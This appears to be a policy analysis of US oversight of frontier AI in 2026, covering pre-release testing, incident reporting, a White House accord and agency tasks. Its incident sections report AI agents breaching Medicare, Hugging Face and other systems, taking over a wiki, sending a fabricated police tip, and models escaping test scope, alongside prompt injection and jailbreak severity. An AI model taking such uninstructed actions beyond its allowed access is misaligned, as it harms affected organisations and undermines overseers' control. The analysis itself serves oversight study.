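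Section 3's benchmark measures capability, so it does not resolve disputes about safeguards, such as the one over Fable 5. If the NSA tests models without their safeguards, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should get the same result, because they share the same underlying model. If it tests them as users would receive them, Mythos 5 could be covered and Fable 5 not. Trump did not specify which version to test. Testing without safeguards better indicates what a thief could do with stolen weights, but a decision about public release should also take the safeguards into account.

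Nor can officials simply require that no jailbreak works. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model immune to all of them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale of severity with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
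- how easily other people could discover it

If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would let officials decide in advance which findings justify withdrawing a model.

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the restricted launch on 26 June, when about 20 companies got access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies' participation, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that OpenAI had "shared" their participation with the government. The difference matters because approval implies the power to reject companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, evidently thought that officials had done more than receive the list. According to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks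 early access*, he wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic had to withdraw its models. This complicates the Center for American Progress's explanation of why OpenAI complied, although Anthropic's example may still have made refusing look riskier. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer.

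Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" implies a licensing authority, which section 3 does not create. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had asked in its client note *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) whether the government might use the early-access timetable to impose "soft mandates", and officials imposed something similar before the timetable existed.

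### An unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalized the voluntary framework and would discuss it with companies the next day. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House also withheld the unclassified framework from the public.

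The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished in September, and the White House gave no indication of when it would release it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged the administration to release the framework, but it does not appear to have done so since.

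Developers have begun using the process, however. In early September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review, and he called the experience "productive". Outsiders cannot tell from his statement whether the NSA designated Astra as a covered frontier model, how long the testers had it, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

The secrecy is hardest on developers outside the largest companies, because a small team that wanted to volunteer would first have to find out what the testing involves. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right has also asked for publication. Testing before release would be especially useful for open-source models because a developer cannot take back weights once they are published,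 whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours.

### Voluntary or mandatory?

Trump's case for a voluntary system rests on innovation. In the order, he attributes American leadership in AI to talent and to a refusal to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation", and promises to work with companies to deploy the best and most secure technology quickly. A statement quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order* called oversight of all new models overreach that would chill free speech and innovation. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout also supports voluntary review and the order's emphasis on defence.

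Voluntary cooperation also has practical advantages for the testers. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and to provide computing power for their research. A company that took part only because the law required it might provide the model without this help. Five leading developers already give CAISI access, so a legal duty would add few of today's best-known models.

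But a voluntary system is weakest where testing matters most, because a developer that expects an embarrassing result has the strongest reason to decline, or to offer a few days instead of 30. Competition also discourages testing. If Larkfield delays its release by a month and a rival does not, Larkfield may lose customers. A duty that applied to both would remove that disadvantage.

In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework with CAISI as the government's primary institution for frontier safety. CAISI would conduct mandatory evaluations of the most capable models, as Zvi describes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. But it could not block a model's deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Developers would therefore have to submit to testing but could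 release a model whatever the result, leaving the government to rely on persuasion, publicity or other laws if the model did badly.

In September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, went further and called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", as reported in The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). His proposal included compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developer intends. The proposal would be much stronger than the June plan if a failed evaluation blocked deployment, but it would add less if the company could approve its own model for release.

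Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It repeated this position on the day an export-control directive forced it to withdraw its own models. It objected that the directive met none of those conditions. The government's letter did not explain the national security concern in detail.

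Both companies have commercial reasons to prefer a law. They can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor can, and both are preparing to sell shares to the public, so an unexpected recall could be very expensive. Their argument is still a good one, because a statute could require officials to give reasons, meet deadlines and treat competing developers alike. The informal process of June 2026 offered none of these guarantees, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

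Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring companies to submit models for testing. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows inspections of property, but no court appears to have decided whether that includes running a company's model. The Congressional Research Service lists one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

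### Who chooses the partners

A bank with early access to a covered model can repair its systems weeks before its competitors, and a security company can learn to use the model before it sells its services to others. Officials who help choose which companies get early access can therefore favour some over others. They also gain influence over the developer, whose first customers may depend on the officials' goodwill.

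Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" and welcomed the fact that it was voluntary. But he told PBS that the government had been vague about how it would choose models for scrutiny and partners for early access, and he described the NSA director's wide discretion as a "dangerous precedent". Stout fears that the process could favour established companies or give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

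These worries hold even without proof of favouritism. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude when Trump put officials in a position to help choose Anthropic's partners. Even an honest decision to exclude a partner would look suspicious if nobody could check it against a published rule.

In October, Liu proposed a remedy through the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A regional power grid operator, for example, could then see whether it qualified and object if officials turned it down. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about how the NSA tests models, and it looks like the easiest improvement to make.

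Liu's other proposal concerns the NSA director, who, as she reads the order, both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch an error. She would have the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. They already have secure facilities and relevant experience, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

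The research centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Many work for the agencies whose judgment they would check, and the NSA belongs to the Defense Department. They might catch a technical mistake but hesitate to challenge a political decision. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost, which would matter in a window of 30 days at most.

### What the secret cyber threshold leaves out

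Some secrecy makes a test better. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, and if that text includes the test questions, a model may score well from memory. Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave this reason for keeping DualChem's data away from the models before testing. The NSA has another reason for secrecy, which is that a detailed list of hacking tasks could help attackers.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for the threshold than for the test tasks. Officials could describe in general terms what a covered model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and still keep the tasks secret. Some caution is reasonable because a precise description might show foreign governments what the NSA can measure. Neither concern explains why the public cannot read the framework's unclassified procedures, including how a developer applies and how officials settle disagreements.

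A broader threshold would be harder to design. Trump could issue another order adding the biological and chemical dangers that CAISI already tests for, but the rest of section 3 would fit them poorly because early access works best against dangers that partners can fix. A software company can use a model to find a flaw and distribute a patch within days. If a hospital learned that a model could help design a pathogen, it could do little about it in 30 days, and giving the model to more partners would mainly increase the number of people who could misuse it. The useful response might be stronger safeguards or a delayed release, but section 3 leaves both to the developer.

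## Reporting incidents, and the companies' own commitments

A pre-release test comes too late to prevent accidents that happen while a developer is still training or evaluating its model. AI agents caused a series of such accidents in 2026, and outsiders often had to rely on the developer to learn about them.

BIS wanted periodic reports from developers. These would have described what a company was building, so they could be due on fixed dates. An incident report describes what went wrong, and the first people who need it are those whose systems the agent entered, because they may have to repair a weakness or save evidence before it disappears.

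### What the quarterly notices would have missed

Suppose BIS's draft rule on quarterly reporting had been in force in the summer of 2026. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI did not find out until August, after its 15 July notice to BIS would have been due. Its next notice would have been due on 15 October, but the draft rule required companies to report only planned training runs and clusters. BIS would have had to ask about accidents in its follow-up questions, which allowed 30 days for an answer. If it had asked on 15 October, the answer could have arrived on 14 November, 149 days after the breach.

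Australia might still have heard nothing, because BIS did not propose to warn victims. The DPA would also have restricted what American officials could share if OpenAI had asked for confidential treatment.

The quarterly schedule was reasonable for training plans, since officials lose little by waiting a few weeks to learn what training is planned for the next six months. BIS needed a second deadline for accidents that ran from the event or its discovery. The Commerce Department had already drafted a deadline of this kind for cloud companies, which would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run.

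### Eighty-four days

The agent that entered the Medicare site was an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used to reconstruct the timeline. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date of the breach in the US, though it was already 19 June in Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

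OpenAI spent about 55 of the 84 days unaware of what its agent had done, and at least 29 knowing but not telling the victim. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second period. A bill in the US Senate would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour limit from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August.

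Developers need better monitoring to discover incidents sooner. By early October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a reason to search less, so legislators who set such a deadline should also require developers to monitor their agents and keep usable logs.

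OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He apologised and said that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Wanting to establish the facts first is common, and a good rule can accommodate it by requiring a short first notice within days and a full account later.

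OpenAI also sent its email to the wrong place, a public mailbox for security tips that staff checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes. Services Australia opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, that afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. The Australian government had added nine days of its own to the delay, which a named contact for AI incidents might have saved.

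The victim, Services Australia, did not want immediate publicity either. On 18 September its head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Governments have reasons to keep embarrassing breaches quiet, so if a reporting system leaves publication to the company and the victim, nobody else may ever learn of the incident.

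### Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure

Two other cases from the same summer had different delays.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent and Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | The attack on 16 July; OpenAI's role later that month |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April onward | By 30 July | 30 July |

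Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed the attack on itself three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The public therefore learned of the attack from the victim, before OpenAI knew of its own role. In the Medicare case, by contrast, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

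On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the evaluations back to April, so the public learned of the earliest one 91 to 120 days after it took place. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). If that sequence is right, Anthropic discovered its own cases within days of OpenAI's disclosure. This supports Kolt and colleagues' proposal that developers share safety information with each other as well as the government.

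Long delays continued after July. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, notes that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim who learns of a breach on day 84 may have less than a week to save the evidence.

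### OpenAI's timetable for itself

On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and reports on six incidents in which its models did not behave as intended. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. More complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable.

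The Medicare breach was not among the six reports. It affected a third party, so it belonged on the slow track, where OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". Some delay in publishing is reasonable, because an early public report could help criminals use a weakness that the victim has not yet repaired. But the victim needs to know at once, and OpenAI has told the Australian inquiry that it now notifies affected parties immediately.

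OpenAI also decides which events to report. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and company officials knew but did not disclose it. After Reuters revealed the episode in September, OpenAI said it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The new framework is meant to cover such cases, but without an outside definition, a developer can still decide whether to report an event by choosing how to classify it.

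### The practices of October 2026

Three federal agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, supplied a definition on 16 October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The document contains ten voluntary practices, written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The first seven cover preparation, detection, response and recovery, and the last three cover reporting.

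The agencies define an "SI control incident", in the text reproduced by the National Law Review, as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have set these limits to define the task or ensure human oversight, but they can be implicit. The Medicare breach would therefore count even if the developer asked the agent to research health spending without writing "do not enter government servers".

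The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system itself causes the problem, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which someone attacks a computer system or its information. The same event can be both, as it was for Hugging Face. A control incident can also occur without any hacking, for instance if an agent makes an unauthorised payment, contacts outsiders without permission or moves a machine in a way its operator had ruled out. Under this definition, OpenAI could no longer dismiss the wiki episode merely because it was not a security incident, although it could still argue that the agents' actions were not "significant".

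A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. If an agent finds a way out of its test environment and a monitor stops it before it acts, officials can still learn which safeguard nearly failed. Near-misses are also the easiest events for a company to keep secret, because they leave no victim to complain.

#### What counts as "uninstructed"

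An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Suppose an agent at Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, reads a web page where a criminal has hidden an instruction to send him customer files, and the agent obeys. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident, though it may well be a cybersecurity incident. It would have been a control incident if the agent had sent the files to a stranger on its own initiative, to finish its task faster.

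The distinction separates two problems with different remedies. A developer has to defend an agent against attackers, but if the agent exceeded its task unprompted, the developer has to find out why. The developer may need weeks to tell which problem it has. The Mitiga co-founder objects that the exclusion leaves out attacks that companies using AI agents have to worry about. His objection would be serious if the definition decided whether a victim heard about a breach. It is better to notify the victim first and classify the cause afterwards.

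Anthropic's cases are also borderline under the definition. The models were doing hacking exercises, with instructions to break into something. Anthropic had told them that they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the live internet by mistake. The agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness caused by human error, and the intended scope of the task was the exercise. This suggests that the cases would count, even though the models had reason to believe that they were following instructions.

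#### What to share, and with whom

The three reporting practices name three audiences:

- **Affected parties.** The developer should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. It should give their security staff timelines and transcripts of what the agent did.
- **The government.** The developer should first meet its legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. It can then voluntarily send information on control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, concentrating on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them.
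- **The public.** The developer should share details where appropriate, and as early as feasible.

Government testers would learn more from these reports than from ordinary breach notices, which may show that someone entered a system but not why an agent tried to. The public would learn whatever the developer considers appropriate to share. Neither audience can count on a report by a given date, and the practices set no penalty for a developer that shares only what the law already requires. State laws impose some incident-reporting duties, which a later section covers.

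The practices may still gain some force indirectly. Frances Green, the lawyer who analysed them for the National Law Review, expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. She also advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction, so that the findings stay legally protected. This is sensible for the companies but could discourage the openness the agencies want, because a transcript sent to a victim or to CAISI is harder to keep out of court.

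Officials also need reports they can compare. Participants in a NIST workshop in May recommended common formats for documenting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They noted that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators often cannot reproduce an incident and must rely on good records. NIST plans to examine what AI incident reports should contain and to update its general guidance on incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

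### The White House accord

Seventeen days before the agencies published their practices, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by independent directors. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text of these four "layers of controls and audits" at length.

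The controls must monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways. The directors receive reports from the company's teams and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

If Larkfield signed the accord and one of its agents then broke into a hospital's website, its monitors should raise an alarm and its internal team should investigate. The auditor could later examine why the controls had failed, and the directors would read the results. The directors could then replace executives or delay products. But all these reports stay within the company and its auditor, and the four layers do not include telling the hospital, the government or the public.

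Trump said the accord has "moral force" and that nobody can enforce it in court, according to InfoCity's *Дональд Трамп и главы IT-гигантов США подписали соглашение о контроле над ИИ* (2026). The signatories left open whether it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can choose its auditor and agree on what the auditor examines, so a clean result at one company may mean less than at another.

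#### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. According to CNA (2026), the White House statement set two deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team and hire its outside auditor. By 31 January 2027 the companies were to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each would "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

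The order of these steps is awkward, because the companies were to hire auditors a month before they had to settle the minimum standards. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, but could not yet check it against the standards. The companies would also set those standards for themselves. Completing an audit is harder than hiring an auditor, and the reported milestones include no date for it.

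The companies also agreed to announce, by 31 December, a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that keep models from entering systems unexpectedly. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives the fuller wording of the White House statement. The roadmap is the only milestone that plainly involves an announcement. The public could learn from it what controls each company plans and when it expects to have them. The government could learn from further meetings whether the teams, auditors and committees exist. Neither would necessarily see an auditor's findings or hear about an incident that the new controls caught.

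### Can the companies police themselves?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Others who oppose new laws include Trump, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Their position has some practical support. The six companies agreed to outside audits in September and to a hiring deadline three months later, which is faster than Congress usually legislates. Only a developer has the full record of what its agents did in training, so even a compulsory system would depend on the developer's staff to search the logs honestly. OpenAI also eventually reported a breach that its victim had missed.

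However, when disclosure was left to its discretion, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a collection of shared software. OpenAI designed and runs its own reporting framework, as Diario TI's *OpenAI crea un marco para informar conductas desalineadas de sus modelos* points out, and the framework's value will depend partly on whether outside specialists can examine the evidence. As with voluntary testing, a company has the most reason to withhold information when it is most damaging.

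OpenAI does not claim that self-policing is enough. Kai Chen, its head of alignment research, said that decisions about AI need evidence that "people outside the companies building frontier models can examine." Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, which the Australian government is considering. OpenAI may benefit from a mandate, because a developer that reports its accidents voluntarily looks worse than a rival that hides them. The case for mandatory reporting does not depend on OpenAI's motive. Requiring developers to send victims a short notice within days of discovery would cost little compared with the search OpenAI is already paying for.

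A president could create part of that duty without Congress. While the DPA remains in force, he could tell BIS to require incident reports in a new rule under section 705, with a deadline counted from when the incident is discovered. Officials would have to connect the incidents to the national defense, which should be easier for an agent that breaks into computer networks than for many of BIS's earlier questions. But section 705 only lets the government collect information, so BIS could not use it to order a developer to warn a hospital or a foreign health agency. A general duty to notify victims would need a statute.

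## What orders require of federal agencies

A president has far more control over federal officials than over AI developers, and most of Biden's order and Trump's assigns work to agencies. Researchers at Stanford University counted 150 separate requirements in Order 14110, and the Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks in Order 14409. An agency can finish a task on time without making any computer or AI model safer, and a task's effect depends heavily on how the president words it.

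### One task, word by word

Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, began as a single sentence in section 2(d) of Order 14409. The sentence set a deadline of 30 days from the date of the order. Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, so the deadline was 2 July.

The responsible official is the Secretary of the Treasury. He must act "in consultation with" the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, and with the Secretaries of War and Homeland Security, who act through the heads of the NSA and CISA. He has to hear their views, but the sentence doesn't give them a veto. For another task, Trump told the budget director to act "in coordination with" other officials, which suggests closer joint work, although he defined neither phrase.

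The order states that the Secretary "shall form" a clearinghouse, which makes forming one mandatory. The clearinghouse had to exist by 2 July, but the order sets no deadline for it to repair anything. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part "in voluntary collaboration", so the Secretary cannot make them join.

The clearinghouse "coordinates and deconflicts" the search for software flaws, so that several teams don't unknowingly scan the same systems. It also looks for flaws, confirms that they are real, ranks them by urgency, and coordinates the software updates, or patches, that fix them. Trump set no target for how many flaws it should handle or how quickly.

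Two limits near the end of the order apply to every task. Officials must act "consistent with applicable law", so the Treasury gains no new powers over companies. The work is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means the Treasury can spend only what Congress has provided. An official who runs short of money can cite this clause to justify doing less. The only cost Trump assigned to a particular department was for publishing the order, which the Department of War must pay.

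Other tasks in section 2 are vaguer. The Secretary of War had to "prioritize" the defense of his department's systems by taking "appropriate and expeditious action", which a single memo might satisfy. The budget director had to determine whether any federal grant programs had money for developers of AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, and answering "no" would have completed the task.

Two of the deadlines also conflict. CISA had 30 days to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But officials had 60 days to set the threshold for a covered frontier model.

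### What became of the tasks

| Order | Task and lead agency | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14110 | Guidance on agencies' use of AI, including chief AI officers (OMB) | 28 March 2024 | Issued that day; replaced in April 2025 |
| 14110 | Report on AI and chemical, biological and nuclear threats (Homeland Security) | 27 April 2024 | Delivered in April 2024 |
| 14110 | Guidelines for safe development and red-teaming (NIST) | 26 July 2024 | Final guides on generative AI risks and secure development, and a draft on misuse, published that day |
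| 14110 | Plan for tools to evaluate nuclear and other risks (Energy) | 26 July 2024 | White House reported expanded test facilities |
| 14110 | Instructions for inventories of AI uses (OMB) | Every year | More than 1,700 uses reported in 2024 |
| 14409 | Prioritise defense of military and national security systems (Department of War and an interagency committee) | 2 July 2026 | No public result known |
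| 14409 | Directives on defending civilian systems (CISA) | 2 July 2026 | One issued on 10 June |
| 14409 | Vulnerability clearinghouse (Treasury) | 2 July 2026 | Announced on 14 July |
| 14409 | Check for available grant money (OMB) | 2 July 2026 | No public result known |
| 14409 | Expand cybersecurity hiring (Office of Personnel Management) | 1 August 2026 | New guidance on 30 July; hiring still below its goal in November |

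### Chief AI officers and inventories

OMB issued memorandum M-24-10 exactly on Biden's first deadline in the table. Agencies then had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, a senior official who promotes the agency's use of AI and manages the risks. For AI that could affect people's safety or rights, OMB set minimum safeguards, such as testing a system under realistic conditions before using it. Agencies had to apply them by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. Most tasks under either order had no consequence this concrete.

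Agencies had to inventory their uses of AI before Order 14110. Trump ordered the inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined, which made those 15 unreliable even though the agencies had completed them.

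Even so, the GAO was able to use the lists in July 2025 to show that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies had grown from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

In April 2025, Trump's budget office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The new memo kept the chief AI officers and the inventories but put more emphasis on adopting AI quickly. It combined the safety and rights categories into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies another year to put safeguards in place. Both memoranda deal with AI that the government itself uses, so agencies learn nothing from them about unreleased models at companies such as OpenAI.

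### Guidelines and weapons risks

The red-teaming task came closer to frontier oversight. On the day of its deadline, NIST published final guides to the risks of generative AI and to secure software development for AI models. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, published a draft guide to preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. The institute revised the draft in January 2025 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order days later. Biden had asked NIST to "establish" guidelines, and it is debatable whether a draft does that. Even a final version would have been voluntary, so developers could have ignored it.

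Biden's order gave three departments tasks related to AI and weapons. Homeland Security had 180 days to report to the president on how AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had to commission a study of AI and biological risks from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The Academies published it in March 2025, two months after the order was revoked. The Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, had to plan tools for testing whether a model could produce dangerous nuclear, biological or chemical information. It had to carry out the plan only as far as the law and available money allowed.

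The Energy Department's task was probably the most valuable of these for testing frontier models. Only people with security clearances can judge whether a model has revealed a nuclear secret, so a developer can't do the whole test alone. A report to the president, however well researched, reduces the danger only if someone acts on it.

### A directive that binds

The clearest result of section 2 of Order 14409 is a rule about patching. On 10 June, CISA (2026) released Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which a statute requires civilian federal agencies to follow. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws first and may postpone the rest. They rank a flaw by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much damage it would do. In some cases, agencies must also check whether an intruder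 got in before the patch.

CISA had probably begun writing the directive before Trump signed Order 14409, since its notice does not mention the order and eight days is very little time to write one. The directive fits the task Trump set, but he may deserve little credit for it.

It also affects private companies. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, responded by making its own matching rules mandatory from 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). A cloud company that wants federal customers therefore has to change how it handles flaws, although neither Trump nor CISA ordered it to.

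Binding directives do not always carry penalties, however. Under an earlier directive, agencies had to report whether they had patched known flaws, but CISA did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Judging the new directive would require comparing how long dangerous flaws stay open now with how long they stayed open before June.

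Faster patching can also do harm. In November 2026 the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who had implemented Order 14409, after a string of outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, attributes the outages to patches for flaws that AI had found. The story does not connect the outages to Gold Eagle or the CISA directive. Still, measuring success by the number of patches would have counted the ones that caused the outages as successes.

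### Hiring

The order required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, to expand the cybersecurity branch of the US Tech Force, a program that brings technology workers into government for two years. OPM had opened the cybersecurity role in April, before Trump signed the order. The administration had launched the Tech Force after pushing out more than 19,500 technology, data and cyber workers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026).

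On 30 July, two days before the deadline, OPM told agencies to include cybersecurity and AI recruitment in their staffing plans and encouraged them to use the Tech Force, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*. That may count as expanding a "pathway", the word Trump used. He did not set a number of hires.

By November, about 500 Tech Force engineers were at work (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*), half the goal for the first group. This figure covers every role, so the number of cybersecurity specialists must be smaller. Roughly one engineer had joined for every 39 of the workers who had left.

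A shortage of applicants doesn't seem to be the main problem. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, a memo sent the day Trump signed the order, OPM director Kupor (2026) counted 1,829 qualified candidates for technology jobs whom agencies could hire immediately. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained in June that bringing recruits on board took too long. Widening the hiring pathway does little if recruits are delayed later in the process.

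### Gold Eagle

The administration announced the clearinghouse 12 days after the deadline, on 14 July (Inside Privacy, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*). The Treasury may have formed it earlier, because the White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws. The White House did not say how many flaws Gold Eagle had received or whether anyone had repaired them.

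Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, uses its newest model to search a widely used program and finds 400 flaws. The volunteers who maintain the program can't repair them all at once, and a bank may be reporting some of the same flaws. Gold Eagle could confirm which flaws are real, remove duplicate reports and tell the volunteers which to repair first. It could then help distribute the patches to banks and power companies.

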